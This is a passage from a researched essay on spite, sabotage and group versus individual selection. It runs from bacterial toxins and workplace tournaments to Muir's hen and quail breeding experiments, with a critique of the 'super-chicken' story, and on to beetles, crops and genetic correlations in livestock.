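The convincing cases involve harm that spares the harmer's relatives. Gardner describes red fire ants in which workers carrying one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. In some parasitic wasps, a host insect contains a brood of genetically identical brothers and another of identical sisters. Some larvae develop early and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Gardner reads this as spite because these larvae give up any chance of reproducing, and the food they free up goes to their identical siblings.

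Bacteria offer the best opportunity for experiments. Many make bacteriocins, toxins that kill other strains of their own species but not relatives that carry the same immunity. Making the toxin takes energy, and in some species the cell must burst to release it, so the cell itself can't benefit from the deaths. In Gardner's model, the producer's relatedness to its victims is −ak/(1 − ak), where k is the share of the group that belongs to the producer's clone and a is the share of competition that is local. For a clone that makes up half the group, relatedness is −1 if all competition is local, −1/3 if half is, and zero if none is.

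*Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea with a toxin-producing strain and a sensitive strain of a bacterium that infects people. The researchers started each population with equal numbers of the two strains and divided it among six tubes. In some populations every tube held both strains, and in others each tube held only one. To make competition local, they let every tube contribute equally to the next round. To make it global, they pooled the tubes, so tubes with more growth contributed more. They ran five rounds of transfer, with six replicates of the whole experiment.

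| Tubes | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| Both strains mixed | Producers gained | Producers gained |
| One strain per tube | No significant change | Producers disappeared |

When the strains grew in separate tubes, the toxin had no sensitive cells to kill. Making it only slowed the producers' growth, so under global competition they lost to the faster-growing sensitive strain. Under local competition, the difference in growth couldn't matter because every tube contributed the same amount. Producers did better overall when competition was local, as the theory predicts, but whether they shared a tube with sensitive cells had a larger effect.

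Inglis and colleagues attribute the gain under global competition, which seems to conflict with the theory, to producers making up half the population. When competition is global, everyone shares the resources freed by a killing, so producers get a useful share only if they are already common. In the researchers' model, if making the toxin reduces the producer's growth by 1% and exposure reduces the victim's by 10%, producers in mixed tubes spread under fully global competition once they exceed 10% of the population. Below that, they need some local competition to spread.

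The two strains also differed in other genes, so the researchers tested a mutant of the producer that lacked the toxin. The mutant had nowhere near the producer's advantage over the sensitive strain, which is good evidence that the toxin was responsible. The experiment is weaker evidence about the b/(N − 1) rule, because that rule concerns harm to any rival and this toxin spares the producer's kin.

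### When a larger population has more spite

The link between harm and small populations can reverse if harm depends on telling types apart. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Each simulated player took both roles. Its offer was either 10% or 50% of the sum, and so was the least it would accept. They call a player spiteful if it offers 10% but demands 50%.

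The model also included prejudiced players, who treated each other more generously and everyone else more harshly, by an adjustable amount. The results changed abruptly when this amount reached 20% of the sum, half the gap between the high and low offers. As the population grew from 10 to 20 to 100 players, spite became rarer at 15% but more common at 25%, where about half of the 100 players were spiteful under strong selection.

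Patra and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. In small populations, mutations and random changes have a large effect and keep other strategies in circulation, whereas in large ones the favoured strategy persists. Spite did not rise sharply when players were harsh to the other type but no kinder to their own. So a large population reliably protects against costly harm to a random rival, but not against harm that depends on who the rival is.

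### Sabotage in human tournaments

Firms use a form of winner-take-all selection when they promote the best performer in a team. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) concluded that when workers' rewards depend on comparison with their colleagues, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

Suppose two workers compete for a promotion worth an extra $10,000. One could withhold information from the other, which would raise her own chance of winning by five percentage points and cost her the equivalent of $300 in trouble and risk. Her expected gain is $500, so withholding the information is worthwhile. If the promotion were worth $4,000, her expected gain would be $200, less than the cost. But the smaller prize would also weaken her incentive to work, because an extra week of honest work that raised her chance by five points would also be worth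 only $200 to her. Lazear therefore concludes that some pay compression is efficient among workers who are compared with one another, not that everyone should earn the same.

Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, review the economic research that followed. They define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning, and find it in sport, war, political campaigns and promotion tournaments. Contestants mostly target the ablest rival, just as the candidate with 9 points had reason to attack the one with 10 but not the one with 7. They also note that the possibility of sabotage makes contestants put less effort into productive work. An able worker who expects to be targeted has less to gain from being visibly the best, so a firm can lose output even if nobody sabotages anyone.

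## What did the experiments with hens and quail show?

Hens on egg farms usually share cages or pens, and they peck one another, sometimes to death. Producers reduce the deaths by trimming beaks and dimming the lights, but trimming damages tissue and hurts the birds. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began trying to breed hens that could live together with untrimmed beaks. People often cite his work as proof that breeding from the best individuals produces killers, although he was testing group selection.

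### Families kept or rejected whole

In the programme described in Muir (1996), *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, hens with the same father shared a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a group, according to its survival and egg production. Laying more than her cage-mates therefore gave a hen no advantage over them in selection, and killing them made her own family less likely to be kept. The cages held nine birds at first and later twelve, and Muir trimmed no beaks after the first generation.

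Between the second and sixth generations, the results in shared cages changed a great deal.

| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If the hens of generation 6 had survived 348 days but laid at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs. Faster laying accounts for the other 56 eggs per hen, and the eggs stayed the same size.

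Muir and his colleague J. V. Craig give a much lower death rate for generation 2, 30.6%, in a 1998 review called *Improving Animal Well-Being Through Genetic Selection*. The 68% figure is more likely to be right for a full year, because if only 30.6% of the hens had died, the survivors alone would have brought average survival to 253 days, far above 169. The lower figure may cover a shorter period or only some causes of death.

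A more serious problem is that Muir kept the unselected control flock in single cages. Its death rate in generation 6 was 9.1%, and the selected hens died no more often than that in shared cages. Muir inferred that trimming the selected hens' beaks would save no more lives. But the comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages in the same years. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and a healthier year or better feed could explain part of such a sudden change.

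The speed of the improvement surprised Muir too. In an interview with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), he said that for the first few generations the flock improved by more than the chosen parents' own advantage over the average. Some colleagues suspected a single powerful gene, and a European audience told him the result was impossible by definition. Griffing's model allows it because total breeding values can vary more than individual scores do.

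### Three lines in the same cages

After seven generations, the researchers compared the selected hens with the control and with Dekalb XL, a commercial line. This time they housed all three lines in cages of twelve as well as in single cages, and left the hens' beaks untrimmed. Muir and colleagues report deaths from 17 weeks of age, when the hens entered the cages, to 58 weeks.

| Line | How breeders chose parents | Deaths in cages of twelve | Egg output in single cages |
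|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | By records of hens tested alone | 89% | Highest |
| Control | No selection | 54% | Lowest |
| Selected | By family, tested together | 20% | Middle |

The earlier generations had no control for comparison. The selected line's 20% is 34 percentage points lower than the control's 54%, which is a large improvement but well short of the fall from 68% to 8.8%. The commercial hens laid the most eggs of any line when each had a cage to herself, but the selected hens laid the most in cages of twelve.

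Pecking caused many of the deaths. A patent application for Muir's later breeding methods, *Incorporation of competitive effects in breeding program to increase performance levels*, reports a trial in which researchers replaced every dead hen to keep the groups at twelve. Each line had 576 places, and between 17 and 44 weeks of age the commercial line needed 287 replacements, the control 128 and the selected line 46. The deaths were also clustered. Among cages that had lost a bird to cannibalism, twice as many had repeated losses in the commercial line as in the selected line. In single cages, no line lost birds to cannibalism.

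In the fourth generation, researchers had also housed selected and control hens six to a cage with none, half or two-thirds of the beak trimmed. With whole beaks, the selected hens survived better and laid more. With two-thirds of the beak gone, deaths no longer differed significantly between the lines and the gap in egg production was smaller. Trimming makes pecking less harmful without changing any genes, so this is good evidence that the lines differed mainly in the damage hens did to each other. Trimming may also explain why family selection failed in an earlier trial with trimmed birds, which Craig reported in 1982.

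The selected hens also survived heat better than control or commercial hens when the researchers exposed the cages of twelve to high temperatures. Nobody had selected for heat tolerance, and Muir and colleagues regard the result as a sign of general robustness. A simpler possibility is that hens are in better condition to survive heat when their cage-mates leave them alone.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behaviour, reports that in their home cages the selected hens fought and threatened each other least and the commercial hens most. In staged contests between pairs of birds, selected and control hens didn't differ, but selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. Because males lay no eggs, the programme could judge them only by their female relatives.

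The plant ecologist Lonnie Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for ‘Goodness’?*, doubts that the hens became more cooperative. Aarssen proposes that the most productive cages held a few dominant hens and many timid ones that avoided fights, ate leftovers and each laid a modest number of eggs. By choosing those cages, Muir would have increased the share of timid hens. Most plants in natural vegetation are likewise small and live on what the large ones leave. The drop in fighting also fits this account, because hens that don't peck back get into fewer fights. But Aarssen offers no measurements of the two types of hen, and the rise in laying from 0.52 to 0.68 eggs a day per living hen is hard to reconcile with cages full of underfed hens.

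### The story of the best hen in each cage

Wilson's introduction to the interview describes a different experiment, in which Muir takes the most productive hen from each cage of nine and breeds the next generation from them. After several generations, the hens are violent and egg production has collapsed. A photograph of one cage shows only three survivors, which have plucked each other's feathers out. Wilson explains that the best layer in each cage was the biggest bully and had succeeded by suppressing the others. Business speakers tell a version in which Muir put his most productive birds, the "super-chickens", together in one flock and all but three died.

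Breeding from the best hen in each cage would test the theory well, because each hen would compete only with her cagemates to be selected. But the abstract of Muir's 1996 paper, the 1998 review and the 2014 review by Muir and colleagues don't mention a line bred this way. They describe the family-selected hens, the unselected control and the commercial hens.

Several details suggest that Wilson's story is about these same birds. He says that selecting whole cages raised egg production by 160%, which matches the rise from 91 to 237 eggs. Muir and colleagues print photographs comparing hens from the selected line with hens labeled as products of individual selection, and the caption identifies the second group as Dekalb XL hens after twelve months in cages of twelve. Wilson's photograph may well show commercial hens too. Since 89% of the commercial hens died, a cage of twelve would have one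 or two survivors on average, so a photograph of three would not be unusual.

The label also appears in *Social Interactions in Livestock*, a set of lecture slides by Bijma, on a graph of deaths in Muir's three lines. The third line appears as "commercial" in the legend and as "individual selected" in a second set of labels. Both names are accurate, but a student could easily conclude that Muir had bred those hens himself by selecting the best individual performers.

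Wilson had already told the story in his 2007 book *Evolution for Everyone*, where the disaster takes six generations. Muir supplied the references for the experiment to Aarssen, whose commentary on the book lists five publications, including the 1996 paper and the 1998 review.

Selecting individual hens in shared cages is also difficult in practice. Muir told Wilson that egg breeders had moved their test birds to single cages because nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. Trap nests, which hold each hen until someone has recorded her egg, would solve the problem but take a lot of labour. According to the published accounts, Muir's programme needed only totals for each family.

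Muir, however, did not correct Wilson. When Wilson asked how surprising the experiment had been, Muir said he had expected the results because he had seen something similar in beetles. Later in the interview he recalled that the company whose birds he had used "to demonstrate the results" was outraged that he had left their beaks untrimmed and the lights on. That remark fits a comparison with commercial hens better than one with a line of Muir's own.

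*Effect of genetic selection for group productivity and longevity* (Cheng, Eicher and colleagues, 2001) describes a line that Muir's group bred for low group productivity and survival, starting from the eighth generation of the selected line. Those hens came from the worst groups, so they cannot be the descendants of the best layers either. An unpublished line bred from cage winners may have existed, but it is more likely that people retelling the story came to describe the commercial hens as such a line.

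### Tested alone, housed together

The commercial hens are still evidence about individual selection, but of a different kind. The Dekalb breeders tested each hen in a single cage and combined her record with those of her relatives. A hen caged alone could not improve her ranking by pecking others, so if selection made the line more violent, it did so through a negative covariance between direct and social effects.

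Muir and colleagues conclude that this is what happened. The control came from a sample of the Dekalb line, and the commercial hens came from a second sample that the researchers took 20 years later. The control therefore shows roughly what the line was like before those years of selection, and the rise from 54% to 89% shows how it changed over them. A 20-year interval is hard to reconcile with a programme that began in 1982 and a comparison published by 1996, unless the first sample was taken several years before Muir started.

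Estimates of the change also differ. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, a later paper on aggression in hens, reports that deaths from pecking and related injuries rose about tenfold in untrimmed Dekalb hens over more than 20 years. The counts of replaced hens differ much less, with 2.2 times as many in the commercial line as in the control.

Comparing one commercial line with one control can't establish what caused the violence. Farms trimmed beaks and kept the lights dim, and the breeding company housed hens in single cages, so violent families would have done little visible damage and the breeders would have had little reason to remove them. Violence could then have increased by chance over the years, without any genetic link to laying.

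Results from other flocks make such a link more plausible. According to the patent application, Emsley and colleagues (1977) found that genes for excitability were associated with slightly higher rates of laying. Kashyap and colleagues (1981) then devised a selection index that rewarded egg production and penalized flightiness, but the hens still became flightier. Flightiness is not aggression, but the result shows that a trait can spread even while a breeder selects against it. Lee and Craig (1981) found that a stock selected for productivity lost more feathers than its unselected control when the hens lived three to a cage.

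Comparisons between commercial lines show the same reversal Muir found. Craig and Lee (1989) compared three lines of hens, both with trimmed beaks and with whole beaks. The line that produced the greatest mass of eggs with trimmed beaks produced the least with whole beaks, because so many of its hens died of pecking injuries. Choudary and colleagues (1972) compared four lines and found that the one whose living hens laid fastest produced the fewest eggs per hen originally housed, again because of deaths. With only three or four lines in each study, these results could be coincidences.

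*Estimation of genetic parameters based on individual and group mean records* (2004) concludes that selecting hens in single cages could work well for hens that will live in groups. It used 17,300 records of individual hens and about 2,500 group averages, from two White Leghorn lines in a commercial breeding programme. When the researchers ranked fathers by how well their daughters laid, the rankings for single cages and group cages hardly differed.

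Both findings may be right. Commercial flocks normally have trimmed beaks and dim lights, whereas Muir kept hens with whole beaks in full light so that the effects of pecking would show. If trimming and dim light prevent hens from doing much damage to each other, the best layer in a single cage is likely to be a good layer in a group too. Single-cage testing would then work only because of those conditions, and a ban on trimming could expose differences missing from the breeder's records.

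Changes in housing could expose them too. European farmers have had to do without conventional cages since 2012, and many hens now live in larger groups. Muir told Wilson that deaths rose dramatically when hens moved to floor pens with ten or a hundred times as much space, because the birds fought over territory and the weaker ones had nowhere to hide. Muir and colleagues also list pecking and cannibalism among the main disadvantages of cage-free housing. They see harm in cages too, where hens have little room to escape dominant birds and cannot nest or dust-bathe.

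### Hens selected in flocks

Breeding from the best layers in a shared flock, where hens can interfere with one another, is much closer to the case in question than the Dekalb programme. The patent application reviews two sets of experiments of this kind, both older than Muir's.

Craig and colleagues (1975) compared lines of chickens selected for egg production under competitive conditions with the unselected stock they came from. Breeders had selected the birds using records from part of the laying period. In adolescence, the selected birds were generally more aggressive and dominant than the unselected ones.

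Lowry and Abplanalp (1970, 1972) compared strains of hens selected in floor flocks, where the birds could interact, with strains selected in single cages. The flock-selected birds became dominant over both the single-cage birds and unselected controls. If higher laying ability alone made hens dominant, the single-cage strains should have become dominant too. The difference suggests that the flock-selected birds became dominant because they had competed with each other during selection.

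Dominance need not reduce anyone's laying, however, since a dominant hen may just eat first from a trough that holds enough for all. Craig and colleagues (1965) and Craig and Toth (1969) measured the effect of dominance on laying by breeding lines for high and low social dominance. The high-dominance hens laid at lower rates. Craig (1970) found that they also coped worse with crowding, although they laid more than the low-dominance hens in single cages. Biswas and Craig (1970) found no difference in laying in single cages, but the high-dominance hens laid much less in floor pens and shared cages.

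Together these experiments support both steps of the argument. Selecting for eggs in a competitive flock makes hens more dominant, and flocks of dominant hens lay fewer eggs. But they don't show that such selection lowers egg production overall. Unlike hens bred only for dominance, hens selected for eggs also inherit a better ability to lay, which may more than make up for the eggs lost to dominance.

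### Quail selected for weight

Muir's experiment with Japanese quail, published in 2005, measured both the trait under selection and the harm. The birds had intact beaks and lived sixteen to a cage with unrelated cage-mates. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on rabbits that summarises the quail results, reports that the quail could feed only once a day and had limited access to the feeder. A bird that pushed its way to the food therefore had much to gain.

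Muir bred two lines for weight at six weeks. He chose parents in one line on their estimated total breeding values, and in the other on estimated direct effects alone. For the second line he used the standard statistical method of animal breeding, which combines a bird's own record with those of its relatives. This method is more refined than picking the heaviest birds, but it too ignores any effect birds have on one another's growth. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* describes it as equivalent to individual selection when cages hold random birds.

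Muir continued the selection for 23 cycles, or about six generations. In the line selected on total breeding value, weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch, or about 12 grams in total. In the line selected on direct effects, weight did not increase, and each hatch had on average 0.32 more deaths than the one before, or about seven more by the end. Both increases are roughly twice their standard errors, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

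Bijma's slides show a starker result. In the line selected on direct effects, weight moved in the wrong direction, and the final death rate was 23.8 (presumably per cent), against 3.4 in the other line. The birds selected on direct effects also gained less weight for the feed they ate. This is a sign of waste, and competition for food would not lower the average weight if nothing were wasted.

According to the rabbit paper, direct effects improved in this line and social effects worsened, so the two changes cancelled out. But the estimates for quail in cages of sixteen gave a negative response term, which predicts a fall in weight. Bijma's slides show a fall, whereas the rabbit paper reports no response. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the theory's claim that selection can fail than to its claim that selection can produce the opposite of the intended change.

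The patent application states that Muir's new methods increased the response by 696% to 1,074% compared with the standard one. These percentages exaggerate the advantage because they are calculated by dividing by the standard method's response, which was close to zero. The gain of about 12 grams is a better measure of what changing the method achieved.

A later trial on the same quail population gives some evidence that the failure was not due to chance. Birds selected in randomly mixed cages again showed no significant gain in weight, while those housed with half-siblings did. However, both trials limited the birds' access to food, and the birds might have competed less and grown more if the feeders had been full and within every bird's reach.

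## Do beetles, crops and other livestock show the same effect?

Chickens and quail are close relatives, and Muir ran the best-known selection experiments on both. Flour beetles and plants are a better test of how general the effect is, because they compete in quite different ways and other researchers studied them.

### Flour beetles that eat their young

Red flour beetles live in flour and eat one another's eggs and pupae. In an experiment reported in 1976, the population biologist Michael Wade started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he founded the next generation from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment each population founded one new population, so large populations had no more descendants than small ones.

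Selecting between populations could raise or lower their size. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) describes large responses within three or four generations, which sometimes differed from the control by as much as 200%. The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine generations. Inbreeding may explain some of the decline, since each population had only 16 founders. But the populations that Wade selected for large size had just as few founders and ended up much larger.

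Ellen and colleagues cite the decline as a case in which individual selection for larger populations made them smaller. That description is a little misleading, because Wade didn't select individual beetles, and a single beetle has no population size. Instead, natural selection favored beetles that left more surviving offspring than others in their container, regardless of the effect on the total population. Since every container contributed equally to the next generation, each beetle competed only with the beetles it could harm, as hens would if a breeder kept the best bird from each cage.

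Cannibalism fits this account well. A beetle that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a future rival of its own offspring, but the population loses a potential adult. Wade found that his lines had come to differ in cannibalism, but also in egg-laying, speed of development and body weight, so cannibalism is only part of the explanation. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) gives better evidence that beetles inherit the habit. In a related species, the confused flour beetle, inbred strains with high and low rates of cannibalism had stayed different for over two decades without selection.

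*Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports another beetle result that is closer to ordinary breeding. Individual selection for a high rate of emigration produced lines that emigrated less. Beetles may leave when others crowd or disturb them. If those that leave are also the ones that disturb others least, their descendants would have little reason to leave each other. In that case, individual selection failed because it bred beetles that disturbed each other less. A response opposite to the breeder's aim is evidence that direct and social effects conflict, but it doesn't always mean that harm has increased.

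In *Multilevel selection* (2005), Goodnight describes a 1990 experiment in which he bred whole communities of two flour-beetle species. He selected for higher or lower population size or emigration rate in one of the species, and all four traits responded. When he separated the species and measured each alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared, so testing only one species at a time would have missed the response. When he paired each species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration rate returned but those in population size did not.

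### Thale cress in groups of sixteen

In 1985, Goodnight compared group and individual selection in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that geneticists often study. He grew the plants in populations of sixteen, with nine populations in each treatment, and measured their leaf area.

For group selection, he kept the three populations with the highest average leaf area, the three with the lowest, or three chosen at random. Within each of these, he bred from the eight plants with the most leaf area, the eight with the least, or eight chosen at random. He tested all nine combinations, so he could see the effect of each kind of selection when the other acted in the same direction, in the opposite direction or not at all.

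Leaf area responded to group selection. Individual selection for high leaf area did not increase it, though reviews disagree about whether it had any effect. Ellen and colleagues say that leaf area did not respond, whereas *Experimental studies of group selection* says that individual selection produced plants with smaller leaf area.

The way Goodnight chose individual plants made failure more likely than it would be if a breeder ranked all the plants together. In the additive model, a plant's score is its direct effect plus the social effects of its fifteen neighbours. Every plant in the population receives the same total of social effects, except that it doesn't receive its own. Apart from chance, a plant's rank within its population therefore depends on A_D − A_S, and it can rise by stunting its neighbours even if it grows no larger itself. For unrelated plants in populations of n, the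 average score then changes in proportion to

var(A_D) + (n − 2) × cov(A_D, A_S) − (n − 1) × var(A_S).

The last term is new, and it means that ranking each group separately favours even genes whose only effect is to harm neighbours. With sixteen plants per group and a covariance of zero, the average falls if the social variance is more than a fifteenth of the direct variance. The same formula would apply to a breeder who keeps the best hen in each cage.

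Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, from Wade's in 1977 to one on soil microbes in 2000, and all twelve found a significant response. Eight of them used red flour beetles, so the evidence is less general than the number of studies suggests. A response to group selection shows only that groups differ in heritable ways. To show that individual selection does damage, a study must include individual selection as a treatment, and Goodnight's list mentions such a treatment for only two studies, the cress experiment and one on emigration in beetles.

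### Varieties that win and varieties that yield

Crop mixtures test a similar idea without a breeder choosing plants. If a farmer sows several varieties together and resows part of the harvest each year, the plants that produce the most seed in the mixture take over the field. In 1949 the American agronomist Coit Suneson reported on four barley varieties grown this way for 16 years. Atlas made up almost nine-tenths of the final mixture, although its yield when grown alone was below the median for the four. Vaughn, which yielded more than Atlas when grown alone, had nearly vanished. In 1968 Jennings and de Jesus found the same conflict in rice, where tall, leafy varieties crowded out short ones that yielded more when grown alone.

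In the same year the agronomist C. M. Donald argued that a good crop plant should be a weak competitor. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* (Vain, Semchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes his ideal wheat as short, with upright leaves and few side shoots, so that it took little light or space from its neighbours. Breeders were lukewarm because they associated weak competitors with weak plants. Yet the short wheats of the Green Revolution fitted Donald's description. Breeders had wanted them mainly because tall plants fall over when farmers use a lot of fertiliser, and reduced competition for light was a side benefit.

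Wheat roots show a similar trend. In *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars*, Zhu, Weiner and colleagues (2022) grew eight spring wheats from north-western China, ranging from traditional landraces to a variety released in 2008. At the normal sowing density, newer varieties produced more growth above ground (a correlation of 0.93 with year of release) and less below it (−0.91). At half that density, newer varieties instead produced less above ground (−0.76), so a breeder choosing the largest widely spaced plants would have favoured the older varieties. The study can't show that reduced competition caused the higher yields, because it covered only eight varieties and many other things changed over a century of breeding.

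A second field trial compared one landrace with one modern variety. Grown alone, the modern variety produced more and heavier grain. In an equal mixture, a variety with no competitive advantage should yield half of what it does in a pure stand. The landrace yielded 73% of its pure-stand amount and the modern variety 30%. These add up to 103%, so the landrace's proportional gain was about as large as its neighbour's loss. The farmer would lose little in the first year, but would lose more by resowing the harvest, as the lower-yielding variety filled more of the field.

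To find out how competition wastes growth, Zhu and colleagues divided pots in half with either plastic film or a fine nylon net. Every plant had the same volume of soil, but water and nutrients could pass through the net. With one landrace plant on each side, plants separated by film produced 33% more shoot and about 26% less root than plants separated by net. Sharing water and nutrients apparently led each plant to put more of its growth into roots, which gave neither an advantage because both did it. The modern variety responded in the same way, but less strongly. Researchers still dispute whether plants respond to neighbouring roots themselves, because soil volume and nutrient levels also affect how roots grow.

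Breeders seem to have weakened root competition without trying to. They usually choose single plants early in a breeding programme, but later judge candidates by the yield of whole plots. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* reports the argument that wheat breeders thereby practised unconscious group selection on roots.

Vain and colleagues deliberately selected whole plots of oats and barley. They started with one cross of each crop, sowed each in eight to ten dense plots, and used all the seed from the plot with the highest protein yield to sow the next generation. They grew two generations a year, one of them in a greenhouse. After eight generations, both crops yielded more grain and protein in the field than the first field generation had, and they had fewer roots, though the gains were slowing. Barley also improved relative to commercial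 varieties grown in the same years, but oats did not.

This is the most direct attempt so far to breed cooperative cereals, but the researchers did not include a line selected for individual plants. All the seed for each generation came from a single plot, so chance could also have changed the yields. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what group selection might achieve than of what individual selection does wrong.

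In 1969 Allard and Adams tested types of barley that had survived many generations in a genetically mixed population. The survivors competed well, but the plants beside them also yielded well, contrary to what Suneson's mixture would suggest. A plant can persist in a mixture without suppressing others, for example by resisting a disease or by drawing on water that they can't reach. Suneson's barley and Allard and Adams's barley grew under much the same rule, with seed from the mixture providing the next crop, so the rule alone cannot explain why the results differ.

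### Which way the correlation runs

Species differ in how direct and social effects are related, and geneticists have now estimated this relationship in many of them. They usually report a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A negative value means that genes good for an individual's own score tend to be bad for its group-mates' scores. If the value is positive, selecting on individual scores also moves group-mates' scores in the direction the breeder wants, whether that is up or down.

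The table gives some of the estimates that Ellen and colleagues collected. It leaves out contests such as cow fights, where the correlation has to be close to −1.

| Species | Trait | Correlation between direct and social effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sitka spruce | Diameter | −0.93 |
| Eucalyptus | Trunk diameter | About −0.9 |
| Hens, crossbred | Survival time | −0.83 to −0.37 |
| Nile tilapia | Weight at harvest | −0.38 |
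| Quail | Body weight | −0.24 |
| Hens, purebred | Survival time | −0.31 to 0.18 (not significant) |
| Pigs | Feed intake | 0.05 |
| Pigs | Growth | −0.02 (not significant) to 0.24 |
| Cattle | Growth in a feedlot | 0.69 |
| Eucalyptus | Leaf disease | 0.8 |
| Mink | Bite marks | 0.90 |

Eucalyptus trees come closest to a pure contest, because most of what a fast-growing tree gains, its neighbours lose. In a model that ignores social effects, heritable differences account for 34–42% of the variation in trunk diameter. When the model includes social effects, the variance in total breeding value, which combines a tree's heritable effects on its own growth and on its neighbours' growth, is only 5–8% of the variation. Breeding from the widest trees therefore can't change the stand's average diameter much in either direction. *Indirect Genetic Effects from Competition in the Clonal Herb Sedum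 album (Crassulaceae)* reports nearly the same pattern in a small succulent. Clones that produced more flower clusters tended to leave their neighbours with fewer, with a correlation of −0.89.

A strong negative correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a decline. The quail had a correlation of only −0.24, yet selecting them on direct effects failed because each bird had fifteen cage-mates and social effects varied widely.

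The effect of individual selection can differ even within one species and one trait. Ellen and colleagues used published estimates to predict how individual selection among unrelated cage-mates would change hens' survival if the chosen parents were one standard deviation above average. They predicted that purebred hens would live 9.7 days longer per generation, while crossbred hens, with their negative correlation, would live 8.1 days less.

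Mink injure their cage-mates, as hens do, but mink that bite tend to get bitten back, while hens that peck others to death apparently suffer no similar harm. Alemu, Bijma and colleagues (2014), in *Indirect genetic effects contribute substantially to heritable variation in aggression-related traits*, studied 1,985 mink on a Danish research farm, where two brothers and two sisters usually shared a cage. After the animals died, the researchers counted the bite marks on the inner side of each skin. The correlation between receiving bites and giving them ranged from 0.55 for marks on the neck to 0.99 for marks on the tail. A breeder who picked the mink with the fewest marks would therefore also be picking the ones that bite least.

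Pigs can affect each other even when the correlation is near zero, as it is for many of the pig traits. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Camerlink and colleagues bred one group of pigs with high social effects on their pen-mates' growth and another with low social effects, while keeping direct effects the same. After one generation the groups grew equally fast, but the pigs with better social effects bit fewer ears and did less damage to tails. The researchers had taken steps to limit harmful behaviour to protect the animals, which may have hidden a difference in growth. Selecting individual pigs for fast growth would have little consistent effect on this kind of biting.

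Ellen and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the correlations. The two eucalyptus results would fit a rule that competition for a fixed resource makes the correlation negative and disease makes it positive, since a tree with a wide trunk shades its neighbours and a tree with infected leaves passes the infection on. Feedlot cattle don't fit that rule, because fast-growing animals there had faster-growing pen-mates. Some of the inconsistency is probably error, because many of the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for muscle area in pigs, for example, is −0.63 but not significantly different from zero. In *Dissecting indirect genetic effects from peers in laboratory mice*, the correlation differed significantly from zero in only 10 of the 28 traits tested.

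Santostefano, Moiron and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect genetic effects increase the heritable variation available to selection*, combined 180 estimates from 47 studies of 21 species. Social effects were largest for behaviour and smaller for traits such as body shape and metabolism. The average correlation was 0.26, which is mildly favourable to individual selection but not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the idea that high performers usually succeed at their neighbours' expense. However, the studies varied considerably, so the average is a poor guide to any particular population. Even within one species, purebred hens would have been a poor guide to crossbred ones.

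## Why does selecting whole groups or families work, and where does it fail?

Breeders seldom know in advance whether the best performers in their flock help or harm the others, but group selection doesn't require them to know. With the hypothetical gene, a hen lays two more eggs and each of her three cage-mates lays one fewer. Her own record improves, but her cage lays one egg fewer in total, so a breeder who compares cages will tend to reject hers.

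### What goes into a cage's average

A cage's average score is the average of its members' total breeding values, plus chance. A hen that harms her cage-mates raises the cage's average only if she gains more than they lose in total, and then the flock produces more too. Group selection therefore moves average performance in the intended direction whatever the covariance between direct and social effects, as long as the breeder tests the birds in the kind of group they will live in.

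The drawback is that a cage's average doesn't show which hen deserves the credit. The breeder discards a gentle hen along with the three bullies who share her cage, and keeps a bully who has three gentle cage-mates. In the formula that Ellen and colleagues give for the accuracy of group selection, if chance played no part, the correlation between a group's average and one member's total breeding value would be

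√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n],

where n is the size of the group and r is the relatedness of its members. For strangers the correlation is 0.5 in groups of four and only 0.25 in groups of sixteen. In groups of sixteen it rises to 0.54 for half-sisters, 0.73 for full sisters and 1 for clones, because relatives share many of the genes that made the group do well or badly.

### Five rules for choosing parents

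Ellen and colleagues, who predicted that individual selection would shorten crossbred hens' lives by 8.1 days, also made predictions for other selection rules. The table gives the predicted change in lifespan, in days, under each rule when selection is equally strong.

| What the breeder scores | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hen's own survival | −8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
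| Her cage's average survival | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |
| The survival of one cage of her relatives | – | +9.3 | +18.0 |
| The survival of ten cages of her relatives | – | +21.5 | +35.0 |

Under individual selection, housing hens with full sisters instead of strangers turns a loss of eight days into a gain of eight. Group selection gains more than eight days even among strangers. In purebred hens, however, where individual selection does no damage, group selection has no advantage among strangers (9.6 days against 9.7). Group selection does better only when the cage-mates are related (22.1 days against 15.5 for full sisters).

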